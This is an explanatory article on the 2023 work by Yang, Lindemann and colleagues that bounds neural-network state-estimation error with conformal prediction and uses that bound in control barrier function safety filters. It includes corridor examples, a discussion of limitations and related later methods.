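# Lars Lindemann on safe perception-based control under sensor uncertainty with conformal prediction

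## The control problem and the two tools it uses

Perception-based control means steering a machine using an estimate of where it is, computed from camera images or laser scans. For example, a small car might drive down a corridor 1.5 metres wide. Its state, the quantities that describe it at one moment, consists of its position and heading. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distances to the surrounding walls, with some noise, and a neural network estimates the state from those distances because no instrument on board measures it directly. The controller uses the estimate to choose a velocity, and the car must not touch either wall.

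Control theory has good methods for this task when the controller receives the true state, but they can fail when it receives an estimate. Suppose the car is 10 centimetres from the left wall and the network estimates 40. A controller that correctly computes what is safe at 40 centimetres will then permit a speed towards the wall that is unsafe at 10. Yun and Azizan (2025) state in *ATOM-CBF*, a later paper on the same problem, that a command based on the estimate can violate the safety constraint unless the controller allows for the error.

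To allow for the error, an engineer needs a bound on its size and a controller that keeps the system far enough from danger to cover it. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023) gets the bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method, and builds the controller from control barrier functions. Shuo Yang, George Pappas and Rahul Mangharam, then at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the paper with Lars Lindemann, then at the University of Southern California. They posted it in April 2023 and published it at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Singapore that December.

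Lindemann is the author most closely associated with conformal prediction, the statistical tool. He completed his doctorate at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in 2020, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in Pappas's department at Pennsylvania, and then set up a laboratory for safe autonomy in Southern California. By 2025 he had moved to ETH Zürich's Automatic Control Laboratory. In his seminar *Safe Control for Learning-Enabled Autonomy with Conformal Prediction* (2024), he argued for the method on the grounds that existing optimization techniques either are too cautious or do not scale. The subtitle of *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), includes the phrase "practical safety guarantees", where "practical" means that the guarantees scale to complex systems, are formal, and can be understood by a novice. The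 last requirement is unusual in control theory, but conformal prediction meets it well because its whole proof is a counting argument.

### The problem in symbols

The car, or any other machine the method covers, moves according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input, for example a commanded velocity. The engineer knows the function f, which describes how the state changes without any input, and the function g, which describes how the input affects the state. Yang and colleagues also assume that the length of ẋ never exceeds a top speed F̄, whatever the state and permitted input. The controller always acts on a slightly old reading, and F̄ limits how far the machine can have moved since that reading.

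The controller receives a sensor reading y = p(x, δ), such as an image or a list of distances, where x is the true state, δ is random noise, and p is an unknown sensor map. The distribution of the noise can also be unknown. It may differ between states, so a scanner can be less accurate in a corner than in a straight corridor, but at any given state it must stay the same over time. Earlier methods mostly assumed no noise, noise with a known bound, or Gaussian noise. Real sensor noise can be lopsided, and a Gaussian fitted to it then gives the wrong probabilities for large errors.

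A perception map q̂ computes the state estimate x̂ = q̂(y) from the sensor reading y. The map can be any estimator but is usually a neural network. The estimation error ‖x̂ − x‖ is the distance between the estimated state and the true one. The network may be slightly wrong even on clean readings, because training never fits perfectly. Noise can also make its estimate far off, even if the network is accurate on clean readings.

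The engineer describes safety with a function h that is zero or positive exactly where the machine is allowed to be. The safe set C contains all those states. The task is then to choose u from the readings alone, for a machine that starts in C, so that

Prob(x(t) ∈ C for all t in a given time interval) ≥ 1 − α.

In this statement, α is the chance that the machine leaves the safe set at some moment in the interval. Yang and colleagues also use α for the chance that the estimation error exceeds its bound at one reading. The two are the same only when the interval runs from one reading to the next, so a long drive needs a smaller α per reading.

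This approach assumes that some inverse map q, even if it can't be written down, recovers the state from a noise-free reading, so that q(p(x, 0)) = x. The network approximates this map. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), which the 2023 controller builds on, makes the same assumption for a sensor without noise. The assumption is reasonable for position and heading, which a single camera image can often determine. It can fail where two places look alike. In a long bare corridor, for example, a scan that reaches only the side walls is the same at the third metre as at the eighth.

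Velocity does not fit the assumption, because a parked car and a car passing the same spot at speed produce the same reading, and no function of that one reading can tell them apart. Yang and colleagues suggest a workaround for future work, in which the network recovers only the part of the state that a single reading shows and a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm that combines successive readings with a model of the motion) estimates the rest. Leaving out velocity is a serious restriction because most vehicles cannot change velocity instantly, so a realistic model of them includes velocity in its state.

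### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

The controller half of the method starts from the control barrier function, a standard tool that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) survey in *Control Barrier Functions*. They define safety as forward invariance of the safe set, meaning that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found the condition for this: on the boundary, where h is zero, h must not be decreasing. The condition is correct but awkward to build a controller from, because it doesn't constrain the system until it reaches the boundary. Some later methods applied the same condition everywhere inside the set. That also keeps the system safe, but it would prevent a car from ever moving closer to its nearest wall.

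A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h for which, at every state, some input satisfies the condition

ḣ ≥ −β(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the chosen input, and β is any strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and the machine may approach the boundary quickly. The permitted speed of approach shrinks with h and reaches zero at h = 0. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild regularity conditions, a controller that always respects the condition keeps the machine in the safe set. The converse also holds if the safe set is closed and bounded, so h satisfies the CBF condition whenever some controller can keep the machine inside. Using the condition therefore doesn't exclude any such set that a controller could keep the machine in.

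In the corridor, let p_x be the car's distance from the left wall in metres, and let the controller set the sideways velocity u_x directly. Yang and colleagues use h₁ = p_x for the left wall and h₂ = 1.5 − p_x for the right wall, and take the smaller as h. With β(h) = h, the left wall's condition becomes u_x ≥ −p_x. The car may then approach the left wall at up to 0.7 metres per second from 70 centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away.

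The condition does not say where the car should go. For that the engineer writes an ordinary controller, which may know nothing about walls, and its output is the nominal command. A safety filter then solves a small optimization problem at each step: among all inputs that satisfy the CBF condition, find the one closest to the nominal command,

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −β(h(x)).

Because ḣ depends on u only linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to repeat while the machine is moving. If the nominal command is 0.5 metres per second towards the left wall and the car is 70 centimetres from it, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 10 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 0.1 metres per second.

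All of this uses the true p_x. Suppose the estimate is always 30 centimetres too large, and the nominal command keeps pushing left at half a metre per second. With the true position, a car starting 10 centimetres from the wall would slow down in proportion to the remaining distance and never arrive. With the estimate, the filter permits a speed of p_x + 0.3 metres per second instead of p_x, and the car hits the wall after about 0.29 seconds, still moving at 0.3 metres per second. This happens even though the filter solves its optimization problem correctly at every step. A CBF normally tolerates some disturbance, since its condition forces h to rise again outside the safe set, but that does not help here because the estimate still puts the car 30 centimetres inside the safe set at impact.

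Dean and colleagues proposed the measurement-robust CBF as a remedy in 2020. It tightens the condition by an amount that grows with the possible estimation error, so it needs a bound on that error. They worked with a sensor that gives exactly one reading per state, and Yang and colleagues point out that the earlier work obtained its bound only for the Nadaraya–Watson regressor, an estimator that averages over nearby training examples. A deep network that uses a noisy sensor needs another method for obtaining the bound.

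### Conformal prediction by ranking

Conformal prediction computes such a bound from past errors without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. The engineer collects calibration data, which are readings that were not used to train the network and for which the true state is known. A network usually does better on examples it was trained on, so a bound computed from those would be too small. Each calibration reading gives one nonconformity score, the number the method bounds, which here is the estimation error ‖q̂(y) − x‖.

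With k scores and failure probability α, the rule is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take 19 scores and α = 0.25. Then (19 + 1) × 0.75 = 15, and the bound is the 15th smallest score. A new error, from a fresh reading under the same conditions, will be no larger than this with probability at least 75%.

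This holds because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 20 errors, from smallest to largest, if they are independent draws from one distribution. It is no larger than the 15th smallest old error exactly when it is among the 15 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 15 in 20. Ties can only raise that probability. The bound is valid for any distribution and any network, though a poor network gets a large bound. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* that the errors need only be exchangeable rather than independent, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution.

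The rule breaks down when there are too few scores. With two scores and α = 0.25, the rank is ⌈3 × 0.75⌉ = 3, and there is no third score. The method then returns infinity, which is valid and useless. A finite bound requires r ≤ k, which works out to

k ≥ (1 − α)/α.

For α = 0.25, three scores are enough, and the bound is the largest of the three. The minimum is 19 scores for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01, and 999 for α = 0.001. These numbers are small by machine learning standards, but the 2023 method needs a separate set of scores for each of many positions, which makes the total much larger.

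The 75% in the example is a marginal guarantee, meaning that the probability is an average over the draw of both the calibration data and the new reading. It does not guarantee 75% for any particular set of calibration data. If many engineers each collected 19 fresh scores, computed a bound and tested it on one new reading, at least three quarters of them, on average, would find the new error within the bound. But if a single engineer calibrates once and relies on that bound for a year of driving, and the 19 scores happened to be small, the bound will be too low all year.

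How much this matters depends on the sample size. When the errors vary continuously, the share of new errors that a bound covers varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. With 19 scores and α = 0.25, that share averages 75% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a bound that covers only 65% would not be unusual. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 points. An engineer who wants assurance about a particular calibration set can also set the bound at a higher-ranked score. With 1,000 scores, using the 80th percentile instead of the 75th gives at least 99% confidence that the bound covers at least 75% of new errors. Yang and colleagues use the marginal guarantee without this adjustment.

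### What was new in 2023

Conformal prediction had already been used in robot control, partly in Lindemann's own work. His 2022 paper with Cleaveland concerned a robot or self-driving car moving among pedestrians. A neural network predicted where the pedestrians would walk, conformal prediction put a radius around each predicted position, and the planner kept the vehicle outside the resulting circles. The bound applied to the pedestrian forecasts, while the vehicle's own state was known exactly.

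Yang and colleagues instead applied the bound to the vehicle's estimate of its own state. They wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use conformal prediction in perception-based control. They also claimed to be the first to provide probabilistic safety guarantees for an arbitrary perception map and arbitrary noise. Yun and Azizan similarly describe the paper as extending the 2020 measurement-robust approach to random sensor noise.

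In the pedestrian problem, Lindemann and colleagues could assume that the vehicle's movements do not alter how people walk, so trajectories recorded beforehand stay representative whatever the planner does. They cannot make the same assumption about perception error, because the controller determines the car's position, and the position determines what the scanner measures. A controller that uses the error bound therefore also changes which errors occur, and scores collected along one set of drives may be a poor guide to the errors under a new controller. This is why the 2023 method calibrates at fixed positions on a grid that covers the whole workspace.

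## Calibrating the perception map

The grid has to cover a workspace, a closed and bounded set of states that contains the safe set. The engineer chooses a distance ϵ and places grid points so that every state in the workspace is within ϵ of one. At each grid point x_j, the engineer holds the car (in practice usually a simulated one) still and collects repeated noisy readings. Applying the ranking rule to the estimation errors in those readings gives a conformal bound Ē_j for that point.

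The total error bound E is the largest of these bounds plus a correction for the gaps between grid points:

E = max_j Ē_j + (L_p L_q̂ + 1)ϵ.

Here L_p and L_q̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor map and the perception map, which limit how fast each map's output can change. If the car moves by a distance d and the noise stays the same, the reading changes by at most L_p·d. If the reading changes by an amount r, the estimate changes by at most L_q̂·r. Yang and colleagues prove that, at every state x in the workspace,

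Prob(‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ E) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof takes any state x and its nearest grid point x_j, and supposes that the same noise δ affects a reading at each. The two estimates are x̂ = q̂(p(x, δ)) and x̂_j = q̂(p(x_j, δ)), and the error at x is a sum of three differences:

x̂ − x = (x̂ − x̂_j) + (x̂_j − x_j) + (x_j − x).

By the triangle inequality, the estimation error at x is at most the sum of three distances. The distance from x_j to x is at most ϵ, so the estimates at these two states differ by at most L_p L_q̂ ϵ. The estimation error at the grid point, x̂_j − x_j, stays within Ē_j with probability at least 1 − α. Adding the three bounds and replacing Ē_j with the largest bound on the grid gives E.

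Reducing the correction can take a lot of data. For a corridor 1.5 metres wide and 15 metres long, dividing the states into cells of 10 centimetres by 10 centimetres by 0.1 radians of heading gives about 142,000 grid points and an ϵ of about 0.087. Distances between these states mix metres with radians, so the engineer also has to decide how to weigh one against the other. If L_p L_q̂ equals 1, the correction is about 0.17. Halving the cells' dimensions halves the correction but requires eight times as many grid points, each with its own set of readings.

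The product L_p L_q̂ cannot be much below 1 for a good network, because the estimate has to move about as far as the car does. Even a perfect estimator would therefore get a bound of at least 2ϵ. The engineer also has to find L_p without knowing the sensor map. Comparing sampled pairs of states gives only a lower bound on L_p, so the estimate may be too low.

### Why recorded drives are not enough

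A controller that uses an error bound changes which errors occur, as Lindemann and colleagues point out in their survey. The bound may therefore not hold if it comes from driving the car around, pooling all the recorded errors and applying the ranking rule once, though this would be far less work. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this problem closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*.

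Suppose the network is accurate to 5 centimetres in the straight corridor but errs by 40 centimetres at the corner, and 5% of the recorded readings come from the corner. With α = 0.25, the pooled bound is 5 centimetres. The engineer uses this bound to build a new controller, which takes the corner more slowly, so 40% of its readings come from there. The error now exceeds the bound in 40% of readings, although the network and the sensor are unchanged. Recording new drives with the new controller would give a larger bound, but that bound would change the controller again, and the process may never settle.

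A bound that holds at every state avoids this. If the error stays within E with probability at least 75% at the corner and at every point of the corridor, it does so for any mixture of the two. However, the noise in each new reading must not depend on how the car reached its position. A scanner beam that sticks for a minute would violate this condition, since the same faulty reading would both steer the car and corrupt the next estimate.

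The probability is over the noise at a fixed state, so it is not the chance that a particular estimate is right. For example, suppose a car stays 10 centimetres from a wall. In 80% of readings the network's estimate is within 5 centimetres of the truth, and in the other 20% a reflection makes it output 75 centimetres. A bound of 5 centimetres is valid at this state for α = 0.25, but every estimate of 75 centimetres is wrong by 65 centimetres. To find the chance that a given estimate is wrong, an engineer would also need to know how often the car is in each state, which the method is designed not to require.

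### Noise that varies and readings that jump

The proof compares the car at x with the car at x_j under the same noise draw, but Yang and colleagues let the noise distribution vary from state to state. On a close reading, these two choices conflict, because the calibration readings at x_j show only how the network handles noise from the distribution at x_j, which may differ from the one at x. If the scanner is much noisier between two grid points than at either of them, the calibration data would not show it. When Lindemann and colleagues restate the result in the survey, they use a single noise distribution for all states, and the proof then works as written.

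The more general claim may be repairable by describing the noise as a random source common to all states, scaled by the state, and including that scaling in the sensor map. The new map would still need one Lipschitz constant that holds for every noise draw. Such a constant can exist if the noise is bounded, but not if the noise is unbounded and its scale changes with position, because larger draws then make the reading change faster, without limit, as the car moves.

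LiDAR causes a different problem at corners. A beam that just touches the edge of an inside corner measures the distance to that edge. If the car moves forward by a millimetre, the beam passes the edge and hits a wall several metres further away. The map has no finite Lipschitz constant across this jump. Estimating the constant from pairs of nearby states would give 500 for a 5-metre jump over a centimetre and 5,000 for the same jump over a millimetre. A finer grid would not help, because the estimate of L_p grows as fast as ϵ shrinks.

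This difficulty too is inferred from the proof, and no one has reported a failure caused by it, but work on a similar car suggests that it is real. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated one-tenth-scale race car that estimates its position and heading relative to a reference path from 21 LiDAR beams. They note that small changes in position can change the scan dramatically, which makes the task hard for a neural network alone. They therefore added a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the state and keeps those that fit the readings. Even so, most of the remaining error occurred near the corner. A network might respond only weakly to any one beam, so that its estimate changes less than the scan does, but the bound in the 2023 paper multiplies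 the two Lipschitz constants and does not account for this.

### How many readings each grid point needs

For α = 0.25, the minimum is three readings per grid point, but with so few, the bound depends heavily on chance. With 100 readings, the rule selects the 76th smallest score as the bound. If the errors vary continuously, the share of errors this bound covers follows a Beta(76, 25) distribution, with a mean of about 75% and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty would give a bound that covers less than 68% of errors.

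The marginal guarantee applies to a state fixed in advance and averages over calibration sets. The controller, however, uses the bound from a single calibration set to decide which states to visit. If that bound is too small in some part of the workspace, the car may go there because of it, and the guarantee does not strictly cover that case.

A calibration-conditional guarantee does cover it. This is a statement of the form "with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration data, the bound covers at least 1 − α of new errors". Lindemann and colleagues give a simple way to obtain one from k scores, which is to replace 1 − α in the ranking rule with

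1 − α + √(ln(1/β) / (2k)).

The added term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. With k = 100, α = 0.25 and β = 0.01, the corrected level is about 0.90, and the engineer takes the 92nd smallest score instead of the 76th. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and an exact calculation with the beta distribution shows that the 86th is enough. The exact calculation also shows that a finite bound needs at least 17 readings per grid point.

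The 142,000 grid points don't need a much stronger correction, even though some are bound to have unlucky calibration data, because the method uses only the largest bound. Each grid point has a true error threshold that 75% of readings stay below. With a probability of at least 99%, the calibration succeeds at the point where this threshold is highest. When it does, the largest bound on the grid is high enough for all the other points too. The guarantee then holds at every state at once, and the controller can use the bound to choose where to go.

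An engineer may also want to know how often the system fails, but conformal prediction is the wrong tool for that. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found that three recent papers on safety verification had used it this way and drawn invalid conclusions. ("Training-conditional" is their term for calibration-conditional guarantees.) The problem arises when the score records only whether a run was safe. In their smallest example, there are two calibration runs, and the method predicts "safe" if at least one was safe. If both were unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but uninformative. When the true failure rate is above the tolerated level, only this uninformative prediction reaches the promised coverage, and it occurs just often enough for the theorem to hold. A prediction of "safe"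 is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that the failure rate is low.

The established way to estimate a failure rate is to compute a binomial confidence interval from a count of failures. Suppose an engineer has already fixed E and finds that 20 of 100 fresh readings at one state have errors above it. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard choice that Coppola and Mazo mention, then puts the true rate between 13% and 29% with 95% confidence. Conformal prediction is for the reverse problem, in which the engineer fixes the rate and needs to find the size of the error. Yang and colleagues use it this way, with a distance as the score, so the objection does not apply to their bound.

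### Alternatives to one worst-case bound

A single error bound for the whole workspace makes the controller as conservative where perception is accurate as where it is least accurate. If the network's error is 5 centimetres in the corridor and 40 at the corner, the controller has to allow for at least 40 centimetres everywhere.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the states into M regions and compute a bound on the perception error in each. They calibrate on whole recorded runs, scoring each run by its largest error in each region, and allow each region's bound to fail with probability at most α/M. By the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), all the regional bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least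 1 − α. The method needs neither a grid nor Lipschitz constants, and its guarantee covers the entire run instead of one reading.

Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to gain speed on the opposite slope. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They used the error bounds to compute the range of positions the car could have reached at each step. With one bound for the whole track, that range grew to 0.94 on a track 1.8 units long, which hardly narrowed down the car's position. With a separate bound for each of seven regions, it never exceeded 0.12. An earlier method, in which the bound varies with time instead of position, gave 0.23. The improvement was smaller on the race car, where Geng and colleagues verified a distance of 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the time-based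 method.

These bounds are valid only for the controller that produced the recorded runs, and Waite and colleagues leave other controllers to future work. An engineer can use the bounds to check a finished controller, but building them into the controller would change it and invalidate them. The regions also depend on the true state. An offline analysis can handle this by tracking all possible states, but an onboard controller doesn't have the true state it would need to identify the current region.

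*Perceive With Confidence* keeps the bound independent of the controller, as the grid method does, and extends it to rooms the robot has not seen before. Dixit and colleagues calibrate a network that draws boxes around obstacles. For each of a few hundred sample rooms, they find how much the boxes must grow to cover every obstacle from every position the robot might view it from. That amount is the room's score, and the robot enlarges all boxes in a new room by the conformal bound on these scores. Because each score accounts for the worst viewing position, the robot may take any route. The method assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the sample rooms, that obstacles do not move, and that the robot knows its own state, which the 2023 method estimates. The calibration also checks only a fixed sample of positions, since checking all of them is impossible.

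A four-legged robot used the method in 30 arrangements of chairs, with a guaranteed safety rate of 85%. The bound enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, and the robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials. Calibrating the same network on errors averaged over positions gave a bound of only 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials. Closed-loop distribution shift is probably not the only cause of this gap. A trial includes many viewpoints, and a large error at one of them can cause a collision, so a bound on the average error would be too small even if the robot visited exactly the positions in the calibration data.

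Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, vary the bound as the robot moves. Each robot follows a leader and must keep it in camera view, and the estimates are worst when the leader is near the edge of the image. Suganda and Hu therefore sort the calibration data into risk groups by how close the leader appears to be to the limits of the view, and calibrate each group separately. Because the groups depend on the estimated state, the robot can select the right bound as it runs. In simulation, their robots held formation more often and tracked their positions more accurately than robots with a single bound. The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run come from the same controller, which is hard to satisfy when the controller itself uses the bounds.

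The grid data from the 2023 method could support a varying bound without that assumption. Given an estimate, the engineer could keep every state whose distance from it is at most that state's local bound plus the correction for gaps. For each fixed true state, the proof guarantees that this set contains it with probability at least 1 − α. The set is never larger than the ball of radius E, but it could have an irregular shape, and a controller would have to check its safety condition over all of it. Yang and colleagues instead take the maximum, so the controller needs only one error bound.

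## Building the controller and deriving its guarantee

Once the engineer has the error bound E, they must choose commands that are safe at the true state while knowing only the estimate. Yang and colleagues borrow a stricter version of the CBF condition from Dean and colleagues, but change how often the controller acts on it because Dean's version assumes a sensor without noise.

### Tightening the condition

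Under the equation of motion ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate at which h changes has two parts:

ḣ = A(x) + B(x)u.

A(x) is the rate without any input, and B(x) is the effect of the input. (Control theorists write them L_f h and L_g h.) The ordinary CBF condition requires A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −β(h(x)) at the true state. Dean and colleagues evaluate everything at the estimate x̂ instead and subtract an allowance for error:

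A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −β(h(x̂)).

If some input satisfies this for every reading the sensor could give in the safe set, h is a measurement-robust CBF.

The values of a and b come from the Lipschitz constants L_A, L_B and L_β, which limit how fast A(x), B(x) and β(h(x)) change with the state. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, then A changes by at most L_A ε between the estimate and the true state, β(h) by at most L_β ε, and B(x)u by at most L_B ε‖u‖. Setting a = (L_A + L_β)ε and b = L_B ε covers the worst case.

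The term b‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. If a car's command is its forward speed, its heading determines how much of that speed carries it towards the wall. A heading error of 0.1 radians can change the speed towards the wall by up to 0.1 metres per second at a forward speed of 1 metre per second, and by up to 0.2 metres per second at 2 metres per second, so faster commands need a larger allowance.

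This allowance can make the condition impossible to satisfy. Where b is at least as large as ‖B(x̂)‖, a stronger input increases the allowance at least as much as it helps, so the condition can hold only if it holds with no input. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out that a valid CBF need not be a valid measurement-robust one, and that finding one may become impossible as the error grows. Some other filters search for a single input that satisfies the ordinary condition at every state the estimate allows. Such an input can be hard to find when a post might be slightly left or slightly right of the robot's path, because steering away from one possible position means steering towards the other. Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the worst case of A and β(h)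 over the possible states but evaluates B only at the estimate. It prevented collisions in their simulations, including one of a quadrotor, but it guarantees safety only when the chosen command passes a further check.

Dean and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated Segway with a constant offset of 0.2 in measured pitch angle. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary CBF filter but not with the measurement-robust filter. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later used the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). According to Yun and Azizan, earlier work had checked the error bounds mainly for constant offsets and classical estimators such as kernel ridge regression, and not for deep networks.

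### Why the controller holds each command

With the noise-free sensor that Dean and colleagues assume, the command is a function of the state, and if that function is locally Lipschitz, the equation of motion has exactly one solution. This argument fails when the sensor has random noise. If the noise is independent from one instant to the next, two readings a microsecond apart can lead to quite different commands, and u(t) jumps so irregularly that the equation no longer has an ordinary meaning. Also, if each reading has a fixed chance, however small, of an error above E, a controller that responds to infinitely many independent readings will almost surely respond to a bad one.

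One way around the first problem is stochastic calculus, the mathematics of systems driven by continuous noise. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) uses it to handle Gaussian noise by adding a term to the CBF condition that depends on the curvature of h. When the state is not known exactly, an extended Kalman filter estimates it, but the filter requires a model of the sensor. Yang and colleagues note that these models are hard to obtain for cameras and laser scanners.

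Stochastic calculus is also easy to get wrong. Clark's paper included a theorem that one form of the condition keeps a system safe with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved it with an uncontrolled particle that moves at random. In this example, h is the particle's position x, and the particle is safe while x ≥ 0. The condition reduces to 0 ≥ −x, which is true at every safe position, yet the particle still wanders below zero. The paper also proved that a second form of the condition works, but this form needs a push away from the boundary that grows without limit as the particle approaches it.

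Yang and colleagues avoid these problems by reading the sensor only at discrete times and holding each command until the next reading. Between readings the command is constant, so the motion follows an ordinary differential equation, and only a finite number of readings can go wrong. But the machine keeps moving during the hold, so a command that was safe at the start may not be safe at the end. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) shows that satisfying the CBF condition only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety, even if the controller knows the state exactly. The controller therefore needs to allow for movement between readings as well as for error.

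The margin Δ covers both. The engineer chooses Δ greater than E and uses it in place of ε in the formulas for a and b. The controller then repeats four steps:

1. Read the sensor and compute the estimate x̂.
2. Compute the nominal command.
3. Find the command closest to it that satisfies the tightened condition.
4. Hold that command for τ = (Δ − E)/F̄ seconds, where F̄ is the top speed.

Yang and colleagues borrow the idea from self-triggered control, in which the controller calculates at each update when to update next. In many such schemes the waiting time depends on the state. Here E, Δ and F̄ are fixed, so the interval is constant. A larger Δ lets the controller hold each command longer but rules out more commands.

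Step 3 is a quadratic program when b is zero. Otherwise, the term b‖u‖ makes it a second-order cone program, which is still convex and solvable with standard solvers. If no command satisfies the condition, a common fix is to allow a small violation and penalize it, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

### From one reading to a whole drive

The proof first bounds the distance between the true state and the estimate during a hold. At the moment of the reading this distance is at most E, with probability at least 1 − α. The machine moves at most F̄τ = Δ − E before the next reading. Hence, with the same probability,

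‖x(t) − x̂‖ ≤ E + (Δ − E) = Δ

throughout the hold.

Next, the proof compares the condition at the estimate with the condition at the true state. Write c(x, u) = A(x) + B(x)u + β(h(x)), so that the ordinary CBF condition is c(x, u) ≥ 0. The tightened condition requires

c(x̂, u) ≥ (L_A + L_β + L_B‖u‖)Δ.

When the state is within Δ of the estimate, c(x(t), u) differs from c(x̂, u) by no more than the right-hand side, so c(x(t), u) cannot be negative. The ordinary condition therefore holds at the true state for the whole interval, and a machine that starts the interval in the safe set stays there. This happens with probability at least 1 − α. If E were zero, the allowance would be a Lipschitz constant times the holding time times the top speed, which is essentially what Breeden and colleagues derive for a known state.

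For a drive of m intervals, Yang and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

Prob(the machine stays safe for all m intervals) ≥ (1 − α)^m.

The multiplication needs fresh noise at each reading, so that the next error has a chance of at least 1 − α of staying within E whatever happened earlier in the drive. If a reflection distorts one reading and is still there at the next, the second error is likely to be large too, and the product may overstate how safe the drive is.

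All m intervals also use the same calibration data, so the multiplication strictly needs a calibration-conditional bound rather than a marginal one.

### The corridor

In the published example, the corridor is 1.5 metres wide, E is 0.34 and Δ is 0.35. The controller sets the car's velocity directly, so A is zero and B is constant. That makes L_A and L_B zero. With β(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, L_β equals γ, and the allowance is simply γΔ. If p̂_x is the estimated distance from the left wall, the two walls give the conditions

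u_x ≥ −γ(p̂_x − Δ) and u_x ≤ γ(1.5 − p̂_x − Δ).

These are the ordinary conditions with each wall moved inwards by 0.35 metres, which leaves 0.8 metres of corridor. One error bound covers both walls, so the second wall does not add to the failure probability.

If γ = 1 and the estimate is always 30 centimetres too large, an ordinary filter drives the car into the left wall. The tightened filter limits the car's speed towards the wall to p_x + 0.30 − 0.35, or p_x − 0.05, so the car slows down as it approaches and never gets closer than 5 centimetres.

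The car's speed limit of 1 metre per second in each direction restricts γ. When the car is touching the left wall, its estimate may be as low as −0.34. The condition then requires a speed of 0.69γ to the right, which the car can reach only if γ is below about 1.45.

The example does not quite fit the theorem, because its state includes the heading, which the model sets equal to the direction of the commanded velocity. A new command can turn the car instantly, so no top speed F̄ limits how fast the heading changes. The argument still works for the corridor because the wall conditions depend only on position.

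### How long the guarantee lasts

Yang and colleagues ran their simulations for 30 seconds with α = 0.25. They do not compute the guarantee for a whole run, but it follows from their formulas. With both velocity components limited to 1 metre per second, F̄ is √2, so each hold lasts 0.01/√2, or about 0.007 seconds. A 30-second run then has 4,243 intervals, and the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.75^4243, or about 10^−530.

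To guarantee 75% for the whole run, α would have to be 1 − 0.75^(1/4243), or about 6.8 × 10^−5. A finite conformal bound at that level needs at least about 14,750 readings at every grid point, more than the 12,500 in the paper's entire calibration set. A calibration-conditional bound with 99% confidence would need about 68,000 at each point.

A larger margin reduces the number of intervals but narrows the corridor. The following figures are calculated from the same formulas with E fixed at 0.34:

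| Margin Δ | Hold (seconds) | Intervals in 30 seconds | Corridor left (metres) | α for 75% over the run | Minimum readings per grid point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.007 | 4,243 | 0.8 | 0.000068 | about 14,750 |
| 0.50 | 0.113 | 266 | 0.5 | 0.0011 | about 925 |
| 0.75 | 0.290 | 104 | 0 | 0.0028 | about 360 |

Even in the last row, where the corridor has closed completely, α = 0.25 would guarantee only about 10^−13.

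These figures are optimistic because a smaller α also raises E. The simulated noise on each laser beam is exponential, and the level it exceeds with probability 6.8 × 10^−5 is about seven times the level it exceeds with probability 0.25. The network combines 64 beams, so its error may grow less than that. But if E reached 0.75, little more than twice its present value, no choice of margin would leave a corridor.

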